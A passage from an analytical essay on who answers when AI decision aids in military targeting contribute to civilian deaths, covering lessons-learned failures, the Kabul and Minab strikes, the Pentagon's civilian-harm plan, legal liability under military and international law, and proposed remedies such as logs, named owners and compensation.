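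Six of the eight complained that they or their colleagues sent in reports and never learnt what became of them. Headquarters could take anywhere from six months to two years or longer to deal with a single lesson, by which time the staff involved had often moved on. Four of the eight said that the reports in their present form were not effective at all, and one had begun to wonder whether they were worth writing. Users of a decision aid could easily decide that reporting errors is not worthwhile, and the number of reported errors would then fall without any improvement in the tool.

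Five people wanted an accessible place to store the reports, even though the Pentagon already had one, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System. Air Force rules required major commands to upload reports to it within 30 days of an event. So building a database of AI incidents would not by itself get people to use it.

Two participants said the small contingency-response teams were an exception, because they often deploy to replace another team and need to know at once what it has learnt. This suggests sending a finding about a decision aid straight to the unit taking over the console, as well as to headquarters.

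Messer selected eight people for their expertise and warns that they are too few to support general conclusions. He also came to the study having had bad experiences as an officer. The study can show how a finding gets lost, but not how often it happens across the Air Force, let alone in targeting units.

### The Kabul strike

The best test of whether the Pentagon learns from a mistaken strike is its response to the one on 29 August 2021, when an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours that led to the civilian deaths. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, had 45 days to investigate and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved.

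Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* adds that he found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and called the strike "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

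That diagnosis may be right, but it makes the repair hard to assign, because a process with many participants may have no single owner. The Pentagon also classified the report and released only a fact sheet, so outsiders could not trace whether its findings led to changes.

Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the findings as too narrow. Said repeatedly warned against extrapolating from a "very unique" strike, which staff carried out quickly and under serious threat. He was right that one strike can't reveal a drone programme's error rate. But calling a case unique gives other units a reason not to look for the same fault in their own work. A random audit of other strikes could have shown whether this one was unique.

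The Pentagon did plan broader changes. In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin responded to the Kabul strike and to press reports about earlier strikes in Syria by ordering a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan appeared that August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It drew on nine earlier studies and included 61 of their 68 recommendations, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

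### What the inspector general found

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its review of the plan on 13 May 2026. By February 2025, the department had rewritten doctrine, hired specialists and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Army had revived a school for red teams, groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, and the Joint Special Operations Command had made training on cognitive bias compulsory before deployment. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the centre had 40 civilian staff at its peak and gave basic training to 212 people from military commands and other agencies.

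But the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The body of the review lists seven as "mostly complete" in February 2025 and four as "partially complete", while an appendix lists six and five. Both counts make progress sound greater than it was. An objective was "mostly complete" if more than half its actions were, and an action was "mostly complete" if more than half the responsible organisations had finished it or were on course to do so. An objective could therefore be rated "mostly complete" when organisations had finished none of the work and were on course to finish little more than a quarter of it.

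Two of the review's criticisms concern how the plan's actions were assigned and tracked. The plan's steering committee did not say which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out, and some of its assignments were as vague as "combatant commands". It also tracked progress with a tool in which organisations reported on themselves, and one official called the tool's data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but policy officials refused to give the inspectors access to the tool.

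In February 2025, the Army and the Pentagon's policy office proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it sharply. The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work had already largely stopped. The steering committee held no more meetings, commands reassigned their specialists, and the Army stopped funding the red-team instructors. Unnamed people with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts removed roughly 90% of the civilian-harm staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The inspector general confirms large losses but gives no percentage.

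The Army also stopped paying for a data platform that would have held reports of civilian harm and the lessons from them in a standard form. The review describes the platform as on track to open in October 2025, but also says that user testing had found it unusable. The commander of the war in Iran later said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). A working platform might have helped, but only if someone had collected evidence to store in it.

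One unfinished action in the plan, which matters particularly for decision aids, required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff put standard terms into doctrine, but the inspector general objected that doctrine is only advice and that nobody had defined how certain an officer must be to identify a target. The Joint Staff answered that the action had not required this. Until someone sets that level, an officer who sees a score of 94% has no common standard for deciding whether it is enough.

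Both of the inspector general's recommendations remain unresolved. The first is for the Joint Staff to give commands sample training and guidance faster, including material on cognitive bias. The Joint Staff said it already shares such material and that its five-phase process for lessons can't go faster without losing quality. The second is for a plan to comply with the laws on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, saw no need for one because the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that having staff was not enough, because the law requires the centre to perform specific tasks.

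A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash" because it played down the damage. The inspectors finished their fieldwork in September 2025, before the war with Iran, so they could not assess how the cuts affected strikes there. They also could not tell whether the plan had reduced civilian harm while it was in operation. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office recommended goals and measures that might have shown this, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation.

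### Unit AI officers, incident reports and audits

CSET wants a "responsible AI officer" to collect each unit's error records, teach colleagues about the tools, pass on new information and report incidents to a higher authority. This officer would know the unit's work and could save a log the same day, but would probably answer to the commander whose output the reports might slow, and could not repair a contractor's software. The command could also easily reassign the officer if its leaders stopped supporting the policy behind the post, as happened to the civilian-harm specialists. An officer who could report directly to an outside test organisation would be harder to ignore.

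At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's involvement to the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties. The current requirement does not specifically cover whether AI contributed to an incident. A yes or no would reveal little, because so many people use Maven that the answer could soon be yes for most strikes. The reports would be more useful if they recorded which function the unit used, whether its output was wrong and whether anyone noticed. To calculate a rate, readers would also need the number of strikes that used the same function without known harm.

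Feldstein called for the Pentagon to use after-action reviews to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) had earlier recommended post-strike audits for a different purpose, to stop units from evading the normal targeting procedure. The joint targeting manual covers deliberate and dynamic strikes but does not explicitly cover strikes in self-defence. In the war against the Islamic State, American forces claimed self-defence in some cases where the threat was less clear. Auditors would therefore have to sample self-defence strikes too, or a unit could escape an audit by calling its strike self-defence.

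Even a small audit could deter a unit that often skips checks. If auditors choose 5% of strikes at random, they have a 64% chance of examining at least one of 20 strikes on which a unit skipped a check (1 − 0.95²⁰). But an audit deters people only if they expect consequences, which also gives them a reason to hide their mistakes. Auditors may therefore be unable to use the same audit both to punish evasion and to collect candid accounts of error.

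### Protected testimony and misconduct

Military aviation deals with this conflict by holding separate inquiries. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force normally convenes a safety investigation to prevent similar accidents. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not discipline anyone on the basis of what a witness says under that promise. A second board collects its own evidence for legal purposes and for a public report. It can use factual material from the safety investigation, such as flight data and photographs, but not the confidential statements.

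The promise exists because the person who knows most about an error often has the most to lose by explaining it. In the tanker case, the log shows that the analyst did not open the second image, but it would not show if, say, a supervisor had told him to clear the queue by nightfall. If he expects punishment, he may not mention that order, and the unit will send him on a course while the supervisor gives the next analyst the same order. In his review of earlier research, Messer adds that fear of reprisal can fill reports with good news.

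The objection is that an inquiry held on a promise of no punishment can become a way to avoid finding out who deserves punishment. A recent American case shows the danger, although it didn't involve a decision aid or, as far as press accounts show, a formal safety investigation. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Officers told the Associated Press that two generals had gone ahead with the plan to use the port despite knowing it lacked defences against drones. The Army's inquiry recommended no discipline. An official said its purpose was to establish the facts and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to AP's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*.

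The official added that evidence of malfeasance would have led the Army to reconsider its approach. But investigators who aren't looking for wrongdoing are less likely to find it. A wounded officer has asked Congress for an outside investigation. Leaving out blame was also not enough to make the inquiry useful for safety. Its report, nearly 400 heavily redacted pages, offers little on how to prevent another such attack and conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

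In the Kabul inquiry, by contrast, one investigator, Said, examined both the causes and possible breaches of the law. He recommended no discipline but left commanders free to impose it, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. An investigator with both tasks can pursue any evidence that emerges, but a witness asked about confirmation bias can't be sure that the answer won't end his or her career.

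Separate inquiries could work better for decision aids than for many older systems, because more of the evidence is in the logs. If both inquiries receive the images, the screen records and the model versions, protecting the analyst's statement keeps much less from the misconduct investigators. They can prove from the log that he never opened the second image. They may still need testimony about what he knew or what his superiors told him, and they would have to obtain it themselves, without the promise of protection.

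The promise should also have limits that witnesses know in advance. It could exclude deliberate attacks on civilians and the destruction of records, for example. An exclusion as broad as "negligence" would cover most of the mistakes that investigators want to hear about, so witnesses would not be persuaded to speak. The contractor's engineers need the same encouragement to speak openly, but the company should not be able to hide a known defect by disclosing it to the safety investigators first. Company test results and customer complaints that predate the inquiry should remain available to both sets of investigators.

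## Who answers when a followed recommendation goes wrong

Misconduct investigators have to prove different things about an analyst, a commander, an official, a company and a state. Suppose the invented strike on the water tanker, which an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all approved from one misleading image, had been real and killed the driver and two people beside the warehouse. Trusting the software is evidence of what each person believed and how good their reasons were, but it is neither an offence in itself nor a complete defence.

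| Who | Main rule | What an accuser must prove | Effect of relying on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Dereliction of duty (US military law) | A known duty to check and a negligent failure to do so | Helps if the tool had earned trust, hurts if training had covered the fault |
| Approving commander | Dereliction, or a war crime | For a war crime, intent or, on a wider view, recklessness | Helps without warning signs, hurts if the commander knew of them |
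| Senior commander | Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known of and did not prevent or punish | May leave no crime to answer for |
| Officials who chose the tool or cut staff | Mostly oversight by Congress and inspectors | No single legal test | Raises the question of what they knew about its faults |
| Contractor | Its contract, and product liability with wide exceptions | A breach, a defect or a concealed danger | Depends on what the company promised the tool would do |
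| State | The law of war | A breach by its armed forces | No excuse if its forces failed to verify the target |

### What the analyst and the commander had to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States has not ratified the treaty but is bound by the duty as customary law. When Britain ratified the treaty, it defined "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

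What is feasible depends on a person's job. The analyst had 19 seconds for each recommendation, so he may not have had time to open a second image for every one. The commander could have slowed the queue or added an analyst, and the people who set up the cell could have put the two views side by side weeks earlier. Kumar quotes commentators who say the duty to gather information before an attack can reach the highest levels of command, so a fast tempo may excuse the analyst but count against whoever set it.

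Failing to verify a target breaches the law of war but is not automatically a crime. In the US military, the most likely charge against the analyst is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew of it or should have known of it from his position and training, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor need not show that he meant to hit civilians.

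The prosecutor's main difficulty is identifying a definite duty. If a standing order required two images for every target, the prosecutor can prove most of the case from the log, but the case is much weaker if an instructor only recommended a second image. A reprimand is easier to justify because an Army administrative inquiry requires only the greater weight of the evidence, while a court martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

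Involuntary manslaughter requires more than ordinary carelessness, and an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is a defence. The analyst honestly believed the label. How other analysts judged it is some evidence of whether his belief was reasonable, and in the invented review only two of eight doubted the label when they had six seconds. The 94% score also supports his defence, unless his course had taught him that such a score means little at sunset.

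The commander can use the same defence, though haste is a weaker excuse because the commander controls the pace. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as Kumar quotes it, requires people to choose targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Under the manual, a mistake that kills civilians does not by itself breach the duty of precaution. But since 2023 the manual has also required commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commander who looked only at the label would have to argue that it was enough to overcome the presumption.

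### Intent and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. Its general rule requires both intent and knowledge. A commander who thought the tanker was a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle, so an honest mistake defeats this charge even if it was careless.

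Other authorities set a lower standard. The ICRC's study of customary law defines "wilfully" as intentionally or recklessly. In 2003, trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar cites both, along with the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese's example of someone who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them. She acknowledges that experts disagree about whether recklessness is enough.

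Part of the disagreement comes from differences in legal training. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), lawyers in common-law countries usually take "intentionally" to mean with purpose or knowledge, while some from civil-law countries extend it to recklessness. The US military takes the narrow view. After the Kunduz strike, it accepted that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

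If recklessness is enough, the case may depend on what the commander knew about the tool. Suppose the model labels 90% of launchers correctly but, at sunset, also labels 35% of tankers as launchers, in a district with equal numbers of each. About 28% of its launcher labels at sunset are wrong (0.35 ÷ (0.90 + 0.35)). A commander who has read those figures and approves the strike without a second view knowingly takes that risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, while one who has never seen them has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. This gives people a reason not to read test reports, unless failing to read them is a breach of duty.

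### People further from the strike

A senior officer who never saw the target can still be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable if he or she knew or should have known of crimes by forces under his or her control and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A Just Security article describes a test that is harder to meet, in which the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Statute applies that wording to civilian superiors, so the article understates a military commander's potential liability.

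Even the lower standard applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the analyst and the approving officer made honest mistakes, a general who ran the cell badly cannot be liable under it, although he could still face a dereliction charge for his own failures.

Civilian officials are harder to prosecute. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, as Just Security notes. A civilian official who abolished the office that used to make a check therefore can't be court-martialed for negligence, though a sergeant who skips the check can. The federal War Crimes Act covers civilians too, but it concerns intentional killing and injury and excludes collateral damage.

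Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, argues that recent cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and the removal of senior military lawyers may amount to a wider pattern of recklessness. This is a serious criticism of policy, but it would be hard to turn into a charge because a prosecutor would have to connect the cuts to a particular strike. At Minab, it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake.

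The case is stronger against an official who knows that a tool mislabels a third of tankers at sunset, fields it anyway and keeps the test results from its users. The users then have a good defence, because they did not know about the errors. Congress and inspectors general can expose the official's decision, but a prosecutor might struggle to find an offence that fits it, because the official took no part in any strike.

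### Suing the company

Families who sued the maker of the targeting software in an American court would face two large obstacles. The US Supreme Court created the first in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

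The second obstacle is the legal protection for combat itself. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that in combat neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people the forces fire at, even when the forces choose the target by mistake. A family suing over the tanker or the Minab school would have to distinguish its case from *Koohi*, which has very similar facts.

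Contractors sometimes lose in court. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued the contractor CACI over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and CACI appealed. But that case concerned the alleged conduct of the company's interrogators, not a product that soldiers used.

The duty to warn in *Boyle* matters most for decision aids. If Palantir never promised that Maven would check the age of a record, it is hard to call the missing check a defect. The company would be in a worse position if it knew that Centcom's staff expected such a check and did not correct them, but nobody has reported that it knew.

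The military can still enforce its contract with the company, regardless of the families' legal options. It can demand repairs, withhold payment or buy from another supplier. None of this compensates the families, and an agency that depends on one supplier may be reluctant to enforce its contract.

### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no one can identify a guilty individual. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. The state remains responsible when it relies on software, because its own people still plan and launch the attack.

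Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake prevents a breach. Just Security describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so a strike on a school is on its face a violation whatever the attacker believed. The United States adds a good-faith qualification, under which an attacker who reasonably believed the target was military does not breach the duty. If the analyst and commander in the tanker case had made every feasible check and still been wrong, the state would have breached the objective rule but not the American version. If its forces had failed to make feasible checks, the state would have breached the separate duty of precaution on either view.

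States must also investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their forces and, where appropriate, prosecute. The Minab inquiry is administrative, conducted under Army Regulation 15-6. Kumar argues that such an inquiry cannot meet these duties on its own, and that past American inquiries considered breaches of the rules of engagement but not whether anyone had committed a war crime.

Legal responsibility is hard to enforce. American law generally bars damages claims against the government that arise from combat or in a foreign country. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. That court could therefore act on Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction in the matter or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto,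 referred the case.

### The UN finding on Minab

The three experts of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran report to the UN Human Rights Council, which scheduled a debate on their report, A/HRC/63/61, for 21 September (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. Their criticism is not limited to the United States, as the report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

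The UN experts attributed the strike to the United States because it is the only party to the conflict with Tomahawk missiles and because media reports said a preliminary American inquiry had found the same. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, they concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" and not collateral damage from the attack on the base next door. They cited survivors who said the school was hit twice, and they found no sign that it was in military use. They then considered what the attackers intended.

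Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com, quotes the UN experts' finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and went ahead recklessly. Anzalone's opening statement that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building" is accurate in that the United States meant to hit the building, but it is easy to misread, because the experts did not find that anyone knew it was a school and chose to hit it.

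The word "indiscriminate" is also open to dispute. It usually describes fire that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military target, and the missiles at Minab hit the building they were aimed at. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes a direct attack on the school based on outdated intelligence. One could argue that an attack on a target nobody has properly verified is not truly directed at a military objective, but a defence lawyer would contest that.

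The Straits Times, citing the UN report, writes that American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. This is hard to reconcile with the press accounts of an old database entry. If someone had recent information about the building, the mistake went beyond an outdated label, and planners would have had a stronger reason to strike and an occasion to look at the site again.

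"Reasonable grounds" is also the standard for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN report is not binding, but Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it adds to the evidence lawyers could use in international courts. Missile fragments and satellite images can show who fired and at what, but they reveal little about what a particular officer knew.

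Published legal analyses differ mainly over intent. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile striking a fixed site on data years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible. But it concludes that the mistake falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school, and it considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge. According to Kumar, more than 100 American international law experts wrote on 2 April that the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) called the strike unlawful and found that guided weapons had hit the school and 12 structures in the compound next door.

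Just Security also considers the later missiles. It counts three hits, more than other accounts, and says that parents were already receiving calls saying that children had survived the first. If officers could have seen the result and stopped the next missile, the duty of constant care required them to look. If the missiles were already committed, the question shifts to the people who programmed the attack.

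President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the US military would "never target civilian targets". If true, these statements answer the charge of deliberately attacking a school, but they do not address whether the military was reckless or failed in its duty to verify the target.

### Why there may be a breach but no crime

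Criminal courts try individuals and can convict only those who had the required state of mind. According to press accounts of Minab, the relevant knowledge was divided among people who may never have spoken to one another.

| Person | Reportedly knew | May not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | That anyone would strike it seven years later |
| Officers who set the alerts aside | Much of the intelligence was old | That this building was a school |
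| Planners using Maven | The building was on the list of targets | The age of its database entry |
| Officials who cut the civilian-harm staff | Fewer people would review targets | Which errors would get through |

Together, these people knew enough to identify the risk and probably to prevent the strike, though perhaps none of them knew both that the building was civilian and that an attack was coming. The state can still be in breach, because it had the information and failed to use it.

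American courts have sometimes dealt with this problem in corporate crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the bank. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it cannot try an organization on this basis. The UN experts' statement that "the US" was aware of a substantial risk makes sense as a finding about a state, but a prosecutor would have to identify a person who was aware of it.

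The officers who reportedly set the alerts aside are the most plausible candidates. Whether they took a substantial risk depends partly on whether a court assesses the risk for one building or for the whole list. Suppose 500 of 1,000 entries were more than ten years old and 1% of those sites had since become civilian. The risk of hitting a civilian building at any one of those sites was 1%, which many people would not call substantial. But an officer who approved all 500 without checking them should have expected five to be civilian, and the chance that none were was below 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

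Criminal liability usually depends on the attack in question, which favours the officer. But recklessness also depends on whether there was a good reason to take the risk. By the earlier estimate, a team of 20 could have checked all 500 entries in a little over four hours. A court might doubt that saving four hours justified a near-certain disaster somewhere on the list, unless current images did not exist or the analysts had more urgent work. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants investigators to establish what those responsible knew or should have known before and during the attack, and those findings could distinguish recklessness from negligence.

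### The responsibility gap and its critics

Well before Maven, philosophers were debating whether anyone is responsible when a machine causes harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience may be unable to predict its behaviour, so he thought it unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), reasoning that the programmer cannot foresee everything a learning weapon will do, the commander does not control which target it picks, and punishing the machine is meaningless. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

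This argument can still apply to decision aids, even though a person approves each target. Approval closes the responsibility gap only if that person could have made a better decision. An analyst with six seconds and no second source can refuse a recommendation but has little basis for doing so.

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which someone is blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on operators who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

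The military record only partly supports Elish. The one letter of censure over the Vincennes did not stand, and after Kunduz the military disciplined people well above the gunship's crew. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Unlike newspaper readers, a military court also has to consider what an accused person could have known.

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that people who choose to rely on an unpredictable tool are not excused by its unpredictability. A commander who sends an untested unit into a town answers for that choice, even if the commander could not foresee each soldier's mistake. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders and civilian leaders share responsibility for autonomous weapons because they decide when and under what constraints to use them. For a decision aid, those decisions include which conditions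 to test the software in, how long the queue can be and what score triggers a recommendation.

This reply works best when the commander knows the tool's error rate. Suppose a command accepts in advance that 2% of approved targets will be wrong, because it believes older methods did worse. It can then answer for choosing that rate, even though nobody deserves blame for the particular tanker. If nobody has measured the rate, it is fair to hold the commander responsible for using the tool without that measurement.

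State responsibility can fill a different part of the gap by giving the families a defendant and, in principle, money. But it does not satisfy people who want a wrongdoer punished, and the compensation comes from taxpayers who had no say in the strike. Many people would find it a poor response to Minab if the United States compensated the families and promoted everyone involved in the strike. Punishing an analyst just so that someone is punished would be no better.

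### Whom observers blame

Members of a court or a disciplinary board may rely on ordinary intuitions about machines when they judge a case. The most relevant experiments come from medicine. In *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors* (2006), Pezzo and Pezzo gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a doctor's decision turned out badly. Participants found the doctor less at fault when he had agreed with a computer's advice or followed it against his own opinion. When he had overridden it, they blamed him about as much as a doctor who had used no computer.

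Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found a similar but more complicated pattern in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a drug dose, a doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. Accepting the recommendation protected the doctor when the dose was standard, but a doctor who rejected an unusual dose and gave the standard one gained no similar protection.

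Following the machine may reduce a person's blame without moving most of it to the machine. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in cars that shared control with a human driver. When both the driver and the car had made an error, people blamed the driver more. Someone who approves a wrong target is in much the same position as that driver, and this result fits Elish's worry.

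*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) presents a case in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system must choose between striking a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child, and cancelling the strike, at the risk of a terrorist attack. More than 80% of the people willing to judge the machines thought that all three should strike. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

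If military boards share the intuitions found in the medical studies, they give analysts a reason to defer to the tool. An analyst who expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding the tool as for wrongly following it would minimise expected blame by overriding only when the tool is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. But if a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the unit would want the analyst to override whenever that chance exceeds 10%. These thresholds are so far apart that even a good course on spotting errors could leave analysts' behaviour almost unchanged.

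In the medical stories, the harm was the same whether or not the doctor followed the computer, but in targeting, a wrongful strike and a missed target harm different people. An officer who approves a strike on a school may face far more blame than one who lets a launcher escape. The readers were also mostly laypeople with nothing at stake. Researchers could give the tanker case to officers who sit on disciplinary boards and vary only whether the analyst followed or overrode the software.

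### Comparing the remedies

Knowledge was divided at Minab, a problem a unit can address by naming an owner for each decision. One person would answer for the age of the target data, another for the tool's settings, a third for waiving an alert and a fourth for approving the strike. The unit has to write the names down before the operation, because afterwards everyone can blame someone else. If the owner of the target data has no analysts to check it, naming that person only decides in advance who will be blamed.

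Retained logs show what each owner saw and did. They would help an honest analyst who could not open the side view in time, and they would also expose a commander who falsely claimed not to have seen a warning. But people behave differently when they know a log may be used against them. An analyst might open the second image for half a second on every target just to log a check. Investigators therefore need to know how long someone had each image open as well as whether they opened it, and unit leaders should not measure care by the number of clicks.

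Compensation without proof of fault addresses the families' loss but not its cause. The American military already makes ex gratia payments, without admitting wrongdoing. Kumar argues that these payments do not meet international standards for reparation, and Human Rights Watch lists rehabilitation and other redress besides money. The amounts vary widely. After Kunduz, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed. In a 1996 settlement over Iran Air 655, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim.

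Local authorities in Minab counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to MyJoyOnline. Payments for these deaths would total about $940,000 at the Kunduz rate, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile, or $28.8 million at the Iran Air rates if every adult were treated as a wage earner. The lower sum would hardly change how a command plans its strikes, and even the higher one might not unless it came out of that command's own budget.

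In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The same rule could cover decision-support tools, but it would need to define how much a tool must have contributed to the violation. A simpler rule would require states to compensate the family of every civilian killed by mistake in a strike, whether or not AI was involved. Families would not have to wait for an inquiry to find someone at fault, and witnesses could explain their errors without affecting whether families were paid. The danger is that a government might pay and never investigate the cause.

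Of these remedies, only contract terms bind the company directly. The contract could require the company to list everything the tool does not check, give prompt warning when it learns that users misunderstand the tool, and pay for faults it knew about and did not fix. These terms need their own penalties because, under *Boyle*, the company has a better defence against an injured person's lawsuit the more precisely the government specifies the design. A government that writes a careful specification therefore takes on more of the responsibility.

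At Minab, having a named owner might have led someone to correct the entry before the strike. Good logs would have shortened the inquiry, and compensation would have helped the families sooner. A contract term might have corrected the staff's belief about Maven. Naming owners costs little money and comes closest to preventing the mistake, but without logs the owners can deny what they knew.

### What a training record can prove

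A training record can help establish whether a mistake was reasonable and whether the person knew about the risk. In the tanker case, the analyst's course had covered decoys but not tankers. His record helps him because he used the tool as his instructors had taught him, and nobody had told him that it mislabelled tankers at sunset. The same record is evidence against whoever knew about the fault and left it out of the course.

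Now suppose the course had covered sunset images, and the analyst had passed a test on them in March before approving the tanker in April. A prosecutor could use the training record to show that he knew of the duty to check, which is an element of dereliction, and perhaps that he knowingly took a risk. Better training would weaken his claim that he did not know. That is fair if he had time to use what he had learnt, but the training record does not show that he faced 31 recommendations in ten minutes, so the queue log has to accompany it.

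Records can also incriminate commanders. Their dates show whether a commander put an analyst on the console after his qualification had lapsed, or after an update that the course did not cover. At Minab, Centcom's course material could help settle whether staff could reasonably expect Maven to flag old data. They had a good excuse if they were taught that it would. If they were taught that it would not, the fault looks more like theirs, unless the warning was on a single slide that they saw once among a hundred.

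An institution can try to shift blame to users by having each one sign a form stating that "AI outputs may be inaccurate and the operator remains responsible", then producing the signature after a disaster. The form does not help the user tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A court or board should give it far less weight than a record that names the software version, lists the faults the course covered, and shows how well the user caught planted errors and how many good recommendations the user rejected.

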